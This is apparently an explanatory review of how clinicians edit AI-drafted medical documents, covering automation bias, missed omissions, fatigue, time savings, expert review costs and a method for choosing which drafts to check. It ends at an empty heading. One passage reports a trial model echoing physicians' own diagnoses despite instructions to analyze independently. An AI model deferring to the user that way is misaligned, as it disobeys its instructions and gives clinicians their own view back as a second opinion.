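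In 48 decisions, the physician's original answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when they thought none of the cited passages supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did.

The difference is large, but Chanda and colleagues did not assign good or bad citations at random. Questions with a wrong answer that seems well supported may be harder, and physicians who already doubt their own answer may be more inclined to see support for another. The researchers call their estimates imprecise and observational for these reasons. Even so, a hospital should not assume that adding sources to a draft will make its errors easier to catch.

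### Why one trial found almost no harm

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The pathologist was right without AI but wrong with it in only 32 pairs, or 0.6%.

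That figure is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. It showed an incorrect diagnosis in 120 readings (2.3%), and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the incorrect one in 93 of them. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist also made an error on the same case without AI. That leaves at most 39 readings in which the model was wrong and the pathologist was right without AI. In 12 of these, or at least 31%, the pathologist gave the model's incorrect diagnosis.

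The physicians in the citation study gave up a correct answer in 17 of 48 such decisions (35%). The two rates are close for such different tasks, although both rest on small numbers. Some of the pathologists' changes would have happened anyway, since people don't always give the same diagnosis twice. In the other 20 pairs that got worse, the pathologist did not switch from a correct diagnosis to the model's incorrect one.

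| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 4 of 18 drafts (22%) | Physicians left the error in about two-thirds of the time |
| AI-trained physicians | 3 of 6 suggestions (50%) | The average score over all six cases was 11.6 points lower |
| Suggested mammogram ratings | 12 of 40 (30%) | Between 19.8% and 45.5% of ratings were correct, depending on experience |
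| Mammograms with eye tracking | 28 of 60 cases (47%) | Sensitivity fell by 32 points on missed cancers, but specificity rose on false marks |
| Lung pathology | 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%) | At least 31% of the correct diagnoses at risk were lost |

The kind of error matters as well as the number. The wrong suggestions in the mammogram rating experiment were artificial, and radiologists could rate most mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. The pathology model made its own mistakes, mostly on cases that the pathologists also got wrong. Even without automation bias, an editor would miss an error that they would have made themselves.

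The pathology trial's results were still good for patients. About 18 of every 1,000 final diagnoses repeated an error by the model, whereas pathologists working alone were wrong about 168 times in 1,000. In the trial, the final diagnosis was wrong more than 340 times when the model had been right and 94 times when the model had been wrong, so overreliance was not the pathologists' main problem.

People do not always trust a machine more than a colleague. In the breast-screening study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from AI, and their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high as after a wrong human reading. But final accuracy was lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians'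 accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice.

### How the draft affects the editor

The experiments measure what people missed much better than they show why. The case of the child with ketoacidosis illustrates how a draft probably leads a physician to miss an error. A physician writing a reply from scratch has to work out what might be wrong with the child before typing anything, while one editing a draft already has an explanation and can begin by asking whether it is reasonable. A stomach virus is a reasonable explanation for many sick children, so the physician may accept it without considering diabetes.

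Researchers have directly measured this decline in searching, but only in images. In the eye-tracking study, readers looking at cancers that the software had missed made 0.44 fixations (steady looks) per second, compared with 0.47 unaided, and each look lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences are statistically significant but only about 6% and 4%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Unless the reduction in looking was concentrated on the tumors, many readers probably saw the suspicious area and decided not to report it. If so, asking editors to look longer would only partly solve the problem.

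A draft also gives the editor a structure, which may make missing topics harder to notice, though this is mostly inferred. A writer has to decide which topics a report needs, while an editor tends to go through the topics already there and can improve every sentence without asking what else the report should cover. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the study by Do and colleagues. For its cooking video, novices left out the baking powder far more often when they edited a draft than when they wrote from scratch. The physicians who edited a faulty reply and left the error in may have done something similar, but nobody recorded what they were thinking.

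Anchoring can affect even an editor who checks the evidence. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that tried to separate anchoring from simply accepting the AI's answer. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered rating before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they had already recorded their own rating, they wrongly revised it towards the AI's in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

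The researchers call the second effect anchoring, though it does not quite fit the definition used here, because the radiologists moved away from their own first answer towards one they saw later. The study shows that a wrong answer can sway people who have already done their own reading, so a missed error does not prove that the editor was careless.

People most often attribute missed errors to the draft's fluent wording, but this explanation has the least evidence. Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. The lighter editing of AI abstracts in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues does fit the idea that smooth, confident paragraphs get less scrutiny than clumsy ones. A direct test would put the same error into a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how often editors catch it.

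The effect of apparent evidence is better supported, though such evidence may either hide errors or help editors catch them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. A hurried reader may take the match in topic for proof. In the study of altered mammogram ratings, by contrast, adding a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI system cut both error rates roughly in half, to 17.8% and 17.2%. Perhaps a radiologist can compare a heatmap with the image immediately, whereas checking a citation requires careful reading. But the radiologists used the heatmaps only in their last session, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

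Trust is another probable cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that people can follow wrong automated advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system's judgment better than their own. It adds that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Nearly all the physicians who edited patient messages said they trusted the drafts, so the survey can't show whether those with less trust caught more errors.

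### Whether omissions are the hardest to see

Omissions matter because they are common. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors in notes written by ambient scribes.

Omissions may also be the hardest errors to catch, since the editor has to notice that something is missing. A well-organized draft probably makes this harder, because each section looks finished.

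AI models that check notes clearly have special difficulty with omissions, but the evidence for people is mixed. The missed cancers in the eye-tracking study and the missing baking powder both suggest that people have it too. But in the study that Fox and colleagues cite, also by Biro's group, physicians did about equally well on omissions and factual errors. Fox and colleagues therefore suspect that the difficulty is specific to models. In the patient-message experiment, five of 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than seven caught any other error, including the typo and the outdated vaccine advice.

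The physicians in that experiment had the patient's message in front of them, so they could compare the reply with it. A physician who signs a visit note at the end of the day has only their memory to check it against, unless they replay the recording. Omissions may therefore be much harder to catch than other errors in visit notes, even if they are no harder to catch in replies to messages. A hospital could test this by removing facts from some notes and altering facts in others, then giving them to the clinicians who conducted the visits to review.

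## How fatigue, workload and the order of work change what is caught

A physician who would notice a missing diagnosis at nine in the morning may overlook it at six in the evening, or a year later, after hundreds of good drafts. "Correction fatigue" can mean three problems. Editors may tire during a session, check less over the months because they have come to trust the model, or miss errors because errors have become rare and people are bad at spotting rare things.

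A break should help only with tiredness, so a hospital needs to know whether tiredness is the problem. Hospitals usually check the edit log, the software's record of when and how much each draft changed.

| Problem | What the log should show | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tiring within a session | Fewer corrections late in a session, with a recovery after a break | Easier cases late in the day |
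| Growing trust | A slow fall in editing over months, which a break doesn't reverse | Better drafts, or editors who have learned to work faster |
| Rare errors | Fewer corrections after the model improves, at any hour and for new and experienced editors alike | Editors who still catch everything but have less to correct |

### What a large European log shows

*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) covers an ambient scribe that clinicians at a health care provider in Sweden used to generate 376,596 notes from April 2024 to October 2025. The researchers excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits and 2,247 with editing times above three hours, leaving 236,153 notes by 1,295 clinicians. The median editing time was 93 seconds.

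They then compared each clinician's first two months with the rest of the study. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards. Clinicians left 42.4% of notes without recorded edits at first and 41.2% later. If clinicians had grown careless, editing time should have fallen and the share of unedited notes risen, but neither happened.

But a flat line doesn't prove that the clinicians were careful, because someone who skims every draft from the first week also produces one. The clinicians had about five hours of training before they started, and Sanmark and colleagues suggest that their habits may have settled by then. The drafts may also have changed over the 18 months. Without a count of the drafts' errors, nobody can tell whether the same amount of editing caught more of them or fewer.

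The unedited notes are even harder to interpret. Users said that some clinicians accepted the note as it was, some moved it into the medical record and edited it there, and some abandoned it and wrote their own. The software recorded which notes clinicians had transferred, but the researchers did not receive that information.

As in the emergency department study, the editing times leave out any reading before the first change, but here they also include pauses between changes. Editing took about twice as long on a mobile device as on a desktop computer, and 55% less time for telephone visits than for visits in person. A shift in the mix of devices or visit types could therefore hide a real change in how carefully people checked.

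The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Excluded notes make up 36.7% of the total, less than their share in either period, and the overall median of 93 seconds is higher than the median for either period. The comparison between periods must therefore use a different set of notes or a different way of averaging. The absence of a large trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

### Tiring during a session or a shift

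No study appears to have examined whether clinicians catch fewer errors in model drafts as a session goes on. The closest substitute is evidence from senior radiologists correcting reports drafted by juniors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 8,338 of these reports from emergency shifts at a Shanghai hospital, ignoring corrections that changed only the wording. On day shifts, seniors corrected 28.9% of the reports from the first part of the shift and 22.2% of the later ones. At night, the rate fell from 22.9% to 19.0%.

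The seniors' fatigue could explain this fall, but so could easier cases or juniors who improved as they warmed up. The pace also slowed, from about 30 reports an hour to 24 by day and 10 at night. Wu and colleagues report only the rate of corrections, not how many errors the seniors missed.

An earlier study, described in *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019), found the opposite pattern. Residents on shifts of more than ten hours wrote preliminary reports that other radiologists later finalized. Major discrepancies between the two versions rose from 1% to 2% in the last two hours of the shift, probably because the residents were tired. Fatigue in the drafter can therefore raise the correction rate, while fatigue in the corrector can lower it.

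A model doesn't tire, which makes a log of its drafts easier to interpret. If a hospital also assigned non-urgent drafts to random times of day, a fall in corrections as the day went on would have to come from the editors. But they might still be catching every error and only making fewer changes to style.

The best evidence on tiring within a session comes from breast screening, and it is fairly reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used data on 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they found did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The average time per woman fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds, and the share of women called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because there were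 fewer false alarms.

These readers became more accurate over the session while working faster and changing less. In an edit log, that pattern would look like fatigue.

In a less reassuring Norwegian study of 610,104 women, cancer detections fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that the order of the cases might explain the fall in detections, for example if radiologists had put difficult ones aside for later. The English readers could also choose when to stop, which a physician with 15 notes to sign before going home is less free to do.

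Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an analysis of 2.9 million radiology examinations in which major discrepancies were more common on long or busy shifts and late in a shift. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into the shift. These studies are observational, but in an experiment, twelve radiologists scored 0.93 for diagnostic accuracy on a normal day and 0.81 after working overnight.

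An editor can therefore probably work for an hour or two without catching fewer errors, but will probably catch fewer by the tenth hour of a shift.

### Checking less as trust grows

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns that automation bias is more common when the automation is highly accurate, so clinicians are even less able to spot the automation's rare failures. *Transparent systems, opaque results* cites research that partly supports this, finding that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement would justify.

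These findings are compatible. An editor who stops rechecking every sentence of a very good model may save time and introduce fewer mistakes, but still miss the one draft with an error that could kill someone. Neither finding shows how the same editor changes over a year of using the model daily.

In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits* (2017), translators who corrected machine translations became faster over successive days. This speedup, which the researchers attributed to learning, saved more time than updating the translation system from the translators' corrections. Without a count of the remaining errors, growing trust in the machine translations would explain the speedup just as well. The Swedish clinicians, in contrast, did not get faster.

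### When errors become rare

Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The practice had missed 30% of the same cancers in ordinary work. All six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

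The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since the radiologists knew that the second session was a test and that no patient depended on it. But laboratory experiments without this difference show the same effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%.

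A better model can make patients safer despite this effect. Suppose editors missed errors in drafts at the rates found in the mammogram experiment. If 500 of 1,000 drafts contained a serious error, editors would miss 12% of them, and 60 faulty drafts would get through. If only 10 contained one, editors would miss 30%, and three would get through. But it would be dangerous to assume that editors who did well on a poor model's drafts will catch the same share of a good model's errors.

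Nobody has shown that the rarity of errors affects people who edit text as strongly as it affects people who search images. Rarity can't be the main reason for the misses in the patient-message experiment, because faulty drafts were common there, but it could make physicians do worse in a real inbox if faulty drafts are rarer there.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several obvious remedies that did not remove the effect in earlier experiments. Researchers had shown people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, filmed them while they searched, and made them wait before answering. The Swedish scribe also uses a forced wait, imposing a review period before a clinician can transfer a note. That may stop someone from approving a note within a second, but it doesn't ensure that they search for errors.

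*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that helped was a short period of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues had more success by scattering known targets through the work, which is one argument for planting known errors in drafts.

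### Whether to judge before seeing the draft

Most editors see the draft first. They could instead reach their own conclusion before opening it, or a hospital could have every case read twice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two approaches for diagnosis.

Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, 27 physicians saw suggestions from a customized GPT-4 before answering. In the other, 43 physicians answered first, then saw the suggestions and could revise their answers. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

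Physicians who saw the AI's suggestions first scored 85%. Those who answered without AI before seeing its suggestions scored 75% at first and 82% afterwards. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so the three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's suggestions first scored 8.9 points higher.

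Judging first took 688 seconds per case against 631, about 9% longer, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant.

The trial doesn't justify always showing editors the draft first. The AI alone scored 87% or 90%, depending on the measure, so physicians could raise their scores simply by following it. An order that encourages agreement will look good whenever the model is better than the physician. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order helps people catch the model's mistakes. After seeing the AI's answer, physicians in the second-opinion group improved their clinical decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

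The trial also found that the model was more likely to list the physician's diagnoses if it had been shown them, even though the researchers had told it to analyze each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A physician who asks for a second opinion this way may partly get their own opinion repeated. Software should generate the draft before the editor enters a view, and hide the draft until the editor has done so.

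An experiment in Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, also supports judging first. Participants who searched the image before the computer's marks appeared missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and had no more false alarms. When participants could decide whether to see the marks, few chose to, so an optional check may go unused.

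In the study of altered mammogram ratings, however, judging first barely helped. Perhaps judging first helps people find things but is less help in sticking to a judgement when a machine disagrees. If so, it would protect mainly against omissions. This is a guess based on two image tasks and needs testing on written drafts.

Reading twice has the weakest evidence relative to the time it takes. Mock jurors were kinder to a radiologist who had read a scan twice, but that does not show how many errors the second reading caught. Becker and colleagues report conflicting results on whether having two people search reduces the misses caused by targets being rare. The extra time also depends on the document. An expert reads a mammogram in about 69 seconds on average, so a second reading is practical, whereas a second reader of a long discharge summary may have to go through the whole chart.

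### What a manager can set

Little evidence supports strict limits on session length. Cervical screening rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and airport rules require one every 20 to 30. But in one airport study described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, found as many simulated threats as screeners limited to 20 minutes.

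Breaks seem to make people feel less tired, but may not help them catch more errors. In *Take a break*, Partridge, Taib and colleagues (2023) studied 45 mammography readers during sessions of just under two hours. Those who had breaks reported less fatigue afterwards (33% against 44%), but both groups were 87% accurate. The readers were not randomly assigned, and nearly half the cases showed cancer, unlike in ordinary screening. Managers should let editors take breaks for the editors' wellbeing, but not count on catching more errors as a result. The evidence for keeping risky drafts out of the last hours of a long shift is stronger, though mostly observational.

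Higher workloads are associated with more errors in radiology, but the studies do not establish a safe hourly quota for editing drafts. A quota also gives editors a reason to leave drafts unchanged. A manager who needs a quota should start low and raise it only if editors still catch the same share of errors.

In the large English screening trial, the second reader went through each batch in reverse order so that the two readers would not both be tired for the same cases. This made no difference to the number of cancers found. Moving editors between models, or having them write some documents from scratch, might counter their growing trust in the models' drafts, but the support for that is only theoretical.

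There is moderate evidence from image search that editors should form their own judgment before reading the AI draft, and mixed evidence from other tasks. Doing so makes most sense where an omission would be dangerous and the editor can see the evidence without the draft. For a visit note, a clinician could type the main diagnosis and plan in a line or two before opening the draft. This would take a few seconds and give the clinician something to check the draft against, although its effect on how many errors are caught is unknown.

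## What correction costs and which drafts to send to an expert

Any safeguard that slows editors down uses up some of the time a draft was supposed to save. To find out how much checking it can add before drafts stop saving time, a hospital has to compare how long it takes to correct a draft with how long it takes to write the document from scratch.

### When editing takes less time than writing

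Editing saves time when:

*reading time + (chance of an edit × editing time) < writing time*

Reading time includes the time an editor spends looking at the material they check the draft against. In an invented example, a physician needs 4 minutes to write a reply to a patient without a draft, 1.5 minutes to read a draft, and 3 minutes to edit one, and 60% of drafts need an edit. Using drafts then takes an average of 1.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.3 minutes, which saves an average of 42 seconds per reply.

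If checking every statement in the draft against the chart raised the physician's reading time to 3 minutes, the average would become 4.8 minutes, 48 seconds longer than writing the reply from scratch. The whole saving in the first case came from checking less. With the full check, drafts would save time only if fewer than one in three needed an edit.

The rule also leaves out the errors that editors miss. To include them, a hospital can add their expected cost, which is the chance of a serious error times the chance that the editor misses it times the cost of the error. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and physicians miss two-thirds of these errors when they read quickly and a fifth when they check fully. About 33 errors then reach patients after quick reads and 10 after full checks. The full checks take 25 more hours in total, or a little over an hour for each additional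 error caught.

Spending an hour to catch a missed case of ketoacidosis seems reasonable. But a hospital that does so no longer saves any time in this example, so it would have reason to keep the drafts only if they improve the replies. To judge that, it would also need to know how many serious errors physicians make when they write replies themselves.

### What drafts have saved in practice

Huang and colleagues ran their X-ray study at Northwestern's 12-hospital system. They compared 11,980 readings that started from a draft with the same number of readings by the same radiologists before they first used the model. The average reading time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. This saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Reading times showed no clear change over the same period among radiologists who did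 not use the model.

The radiologists saved this time even though they changed most of the drafts. Their changes amounted to 31% of the draft's word count in the typical chest report and 63% in the typical report on another part of the body. The study found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two kinds of report. A draft that will probably need edits can therefore still save time if the edits are quick, and the number of words changed is a poor guide to how long the edits take.

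Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no significant difference in accuracy or wording. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the draft-based reports and 16 of the earlier ones, but these counts exclude errors that nobody noticed. Radiologists also had to select the draft in their software, so they may have used it more for easy cases.

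Huang and colleagues report a total saving of more than 63 hours. Their own average implies about 98 hours, which fits better with their estimate that the work would need 67 shifts instead of 79.

Whether editing an AI draft saves time may depend on the document. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial in Kyoto in which 17 physicians wrote a discharge summary and then a referral letter for each of six invented eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from a template. Editing took about 59 seconds less than writing for the summaries but 53 seconds more for the referrals, though both differences could be due to chance.

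The researchers suggest that physicians differ more in how they like to present a case in a referral, so a draft from a fixed template needs more rewriting. The order of the tasks may also have mattered. The physicians had just summarized the same patient before writing the referral, so a short letter was probably easy to write from scratch.

The Kyoto trial also measured quality. Specialists who did not know how each document was made scored the edited summaries 7.8 out of 10, the physicians' own summaries 6.9 and the unedited drafts 6.0. For referrals, the scores were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. In the main analysis, only the edited referrals' advantage over the physicians' own was statistically significant, and a single specialist scored each case. Still, the extra minute spent on a referral may have produced a better letter, which a hospital would miss if it measured only time.

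The savings are smaller for replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analyzed the software logs of 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the professionals started from 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Their median response time was 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one, a saving of about 7%. They chose when to use a draft, so they may have picked the easiest messages to answer.

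Time spent on unused drafts can easily cancel this saving. If professionals see 1,000 drafts and use 194 of them, saving 24 seconds each time, they save about 78 minutes. They lose all of that time if they spend more than about 6 seconds on each of the 806 drafts they don't use.

Six seconds is a short time to read and reject a medical letter. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message, or 27 seconds for a message that takes 20 seconds to read. Nobody knows how often the professionals read the drafts they didn't use. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no response, so many of the drafts could not have saved any time. The researchers recommend generating drafts only for messages where they are likely to help.

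An earlier study of 122 physicians in San Diego fits this account. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* reports that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer replies.

| Document | Time without a draft | Time with a draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT report (Acosta and colleagues) | 573 seconds | 435 seconds | 24% less |
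| X-ray report (Huang and colleagues) | 189 seconds | 160 seconds | 15.5% less |
| Discharge summary (Takayama and colleagues) | About 446 seconds | About 387 seconds | 13% less, possibly by chance |
| Reply to a patient (Mandal and colleagues) | 355 seconds | 331 seconds | 7% less |
| Referral letter (Takayama and colleagues) | About 170 seconds | About 223 seconds | 31% more, possibly by chance |

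None of these studies reports what share of the drafts' errors the editors caught. The editors may therefore have saved some of the time by checking less, as in the invented example.

### What a 26% cut in editing means

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known estimate for patient messages, a cut of about a quarter in clinicians' editing. It drew on 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large American health system, using 144,000 to train models and the rest to build tests. The estimate comes from a judging model rather than from timing clinicians. The model compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and counted what the clinician would have had to delete and add.

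The best commercial model the researchers tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. One of their own small models, trained on the hospital's messages, scored 0.25. They interpret these scores as a 25% to 26% reduction in clinicians' edits.

The reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft and writing the whole reply. On average, about 20% of the content of Gemini's drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered about 43% of what the clinician wrote. For example, a 15-sentence draft might share 3 sentences with a 7-sentence reply. The clinician would have to delete 12 sentences and write 4, making 16 changes. That is 27% fewer than the 22 needed to delete the whole draft and write the whole reply. But a clinician who never received a draft would only have to write 7 sentences, so the draft saves time only if reading 15 sentences and deleting 12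 of them is quicker than writing the 3 shared sentences.

A low score doesn't mean a draft is wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, the average score was 0.24. Competent clinicians answer the same message differently, so even an excellent draft may need a lot of editing before a particular clinician is happy to send it.

Some differences between the drafts and the clinicians' replies matter more than style. About 36% of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2% of the drafts from small models that had received no special instructions or training. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The draft said that the drug might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether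 she could be pregnant. This draft fails the break-even rule because the physician had to read it, decide that it had missed the point and then write the reply anyway.

Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it. He guesses that physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content before drafts bring a substantial benefit. He also said colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages. The team has not yet studied how long the editing takes.

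### Who pays for the correction

A signer's edits cost a developer very little. If a full check adds 1.5 minutes to every draft, either the hospital pays for the extra time or the physician works unpaid in the evening, and the developer gets better corrections for free.

Developers can also hire experts by the hour. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to evaluate and train AI systems, advertises average pay of $86 an hour, according to Fortune (2026). Physicians can earn more. Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offers American doctors $130 to $180 an hour to help develop and evaluate medical AI for a leading laboratory. A listing on the job board of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) offers up to $120 an hour for reviewing and ranking AI outputs.

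Rates vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared advertised pay on December 4, 2026, for jobs open to American residents. For experts in law, medicine and finance, typical rates ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest-paying. A developer that hires through a platform probably pays a fee on top of the expert's pay.

At Mercor's rates for doctors, a 4.8-minute correction would cost $10 to $14, so correcting 10,000 drafts would cost $104,000 to $144,000. Careful judgments cost far more. Nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours judging 25 simulated edits for Jeong and colleagues, which would cost $1,935 at $86 an hour, or about $77 per edit.

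The developer can pay an expert to read more slowly than most signers do, but the expert still won't know the patient as the signer does. At these prices, a developer will want to send experts only the drafts that are likely to need their correction.

### Choosing drafts by the chance of an edit

In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) formulate this choice as a mathematical problem called Edit Discovery Optimization. The editor can be a human expert, a stronger model, or the same model with more time or information. The editor either confirms or changes each draft it receives, and someone must choose which drafts to send before knowing whether the editor will change them.

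The *edit probability* of a draft is the chance that the editor would change it. A selection rule can go wrong in two ways:

- The Type I error is the share of reviewed drafts that the editor confirms without a change. These reviews produced no correction.
- The Type II error is the share of skipped drafts that the editor would have changed.

The *budget* limits the total money or minutes used for reviewing. The aim is to minimize the Type II error while keeping the Type I error below a chosen limit and staying within the budget.

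Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the best rule has a simple form. Send a draft to the editor if:

*edit probability > alpha + beta × cost of reviewing it*

A draft must have an edit probability of at least alpha to be sent to an expert, however cheap it is to review. If the limit on unnecessary reviews has no effect, alpha equals the share of skipped drafts that need an edit, because sending a draft whose edit probability is above that share lowers it. A stricter limit can raise alpha.

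Beta is the value placed on the editor's time. It is zero when the budget covers every draft that passes alpha. Otherwise, it rises until the selected drafts fit the budget.

For an invented example, let alpha be 0.20 and beta 0.05 per minute.

| Draft | Edit probability | Minutes to review | Threshold | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply about a repeat prescription | 0.15 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
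| Report on a normal-looking X-ray | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Clinic note with a new drug | 0.50 | 4 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Reply about chest pain | 0.70 | 2 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Discharge summary | 0.60 | 10 | 0.70 | No |

The three selected drafts take 7 minutes to review. On average, the editor will change 1.5 of them, so the expected Type I error is 50%. The two skipped drafts have an average edit probability of 37.5%, which is the expected Type II error. With a larger budget, beta could fall to 0.03. The threshold for the discharge summary would then drop to 0.50, and the editor would review it too, bringing the total review time to 17 minutes.

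The rule skips the discharge summary at first because it is long, although it is the second most likely draft to need an edit. A single wrong dose in it could do more harm than every possible mistake in the X-ray report, but the rule treats every edit as equally valuable. A hospital would have to weight the probability of an edit by the harm an error could cause.

In medicine, whoever signs a draft still has to read it, so a hospital would use the rule to choose which drafts get a full check or go to a second expert. In the reply example, a full check takes 1.5 minutes longer than a quick reading. Physicians could fully check up to 46% of the drafts and still finish sooner than if they wrote every reply themselves.

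### How well the method finds mistakes

In practice, nobody knows the edit probabilities in advance, so the researchers' algorithm, EDIT, estimates them with a small language model and updates the estimates after each batch of reviews. It raises alpha when editors confirm too many drafts and lowers it when they confirm few.

To test it, Mirrokni and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model from Meta, answer questions from four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In each of 250 rounds, a selection method received ten answers and could send up to five for correction. An answer counted as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark's answer key. The researchers compared their method with asking Llama to pick the answers most in need of correction, and with a version of EDIT that used random scores.

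| Benchmark | Wrong answers found by EDIT | Found when Llama chose | Found with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.4% | 62.1% | 15.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 70.3% | 23.8% | 40.1% |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 41.1% | 22.3% | 10.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.4% | 30.6% | 47.2% |

EDIT found the most wrong answers on all four benchmarks, but the methods sent different numbers of answers for review. On MMLU-Pro, the published figures imply that EDIT sent about 1,250 of the 2,500 answers and Llama about 600. EDIT found 70.3% of the mistakes there, but sending half the answers at random would have found about half of them. The difference between those two shares is a fairer measure of how well EDIT picks out wrong answers.

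Llama's own choices were poor for another reason. On MMLU-Pro, 46.5% of the answers it picked were wrong, compared with 47.4% of all its answers. It could not tell its mistakes from its correct answers on that benchmark, and GPQA gave a similar result. Asking a drafting model which of its drafts need checking may therefore be no better than choosing at random, although newer models could do better. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the best method was to have the model estimate an edit probability for each answer separately, then select answers using EDIT's rule. This found 93.9% of the wrong answers.

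The test probably makes any method that learns look better than it would in a hospital, where nearly all drafts are new. The researchers drew the answers from a fixed pool and put them back each time. With 2,500 draws from a 500-problem benchmark, many answers came up repeatedly, and EDIT could learn from the first review that a particular answer was wrong.

The mathematical guarantee also covers less than a hospital might assume. EDIT always stays within the budget and keeps the average Type I error close to its limit (within 4.4 percentage points over the 250 rounds). The errors that matter for patients are Type II errors, where a draft with mistakes is skipped. The guarantee doesn't cover these, because nobody looks at the skipped drafts.

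### When editors confirm a faulty draft

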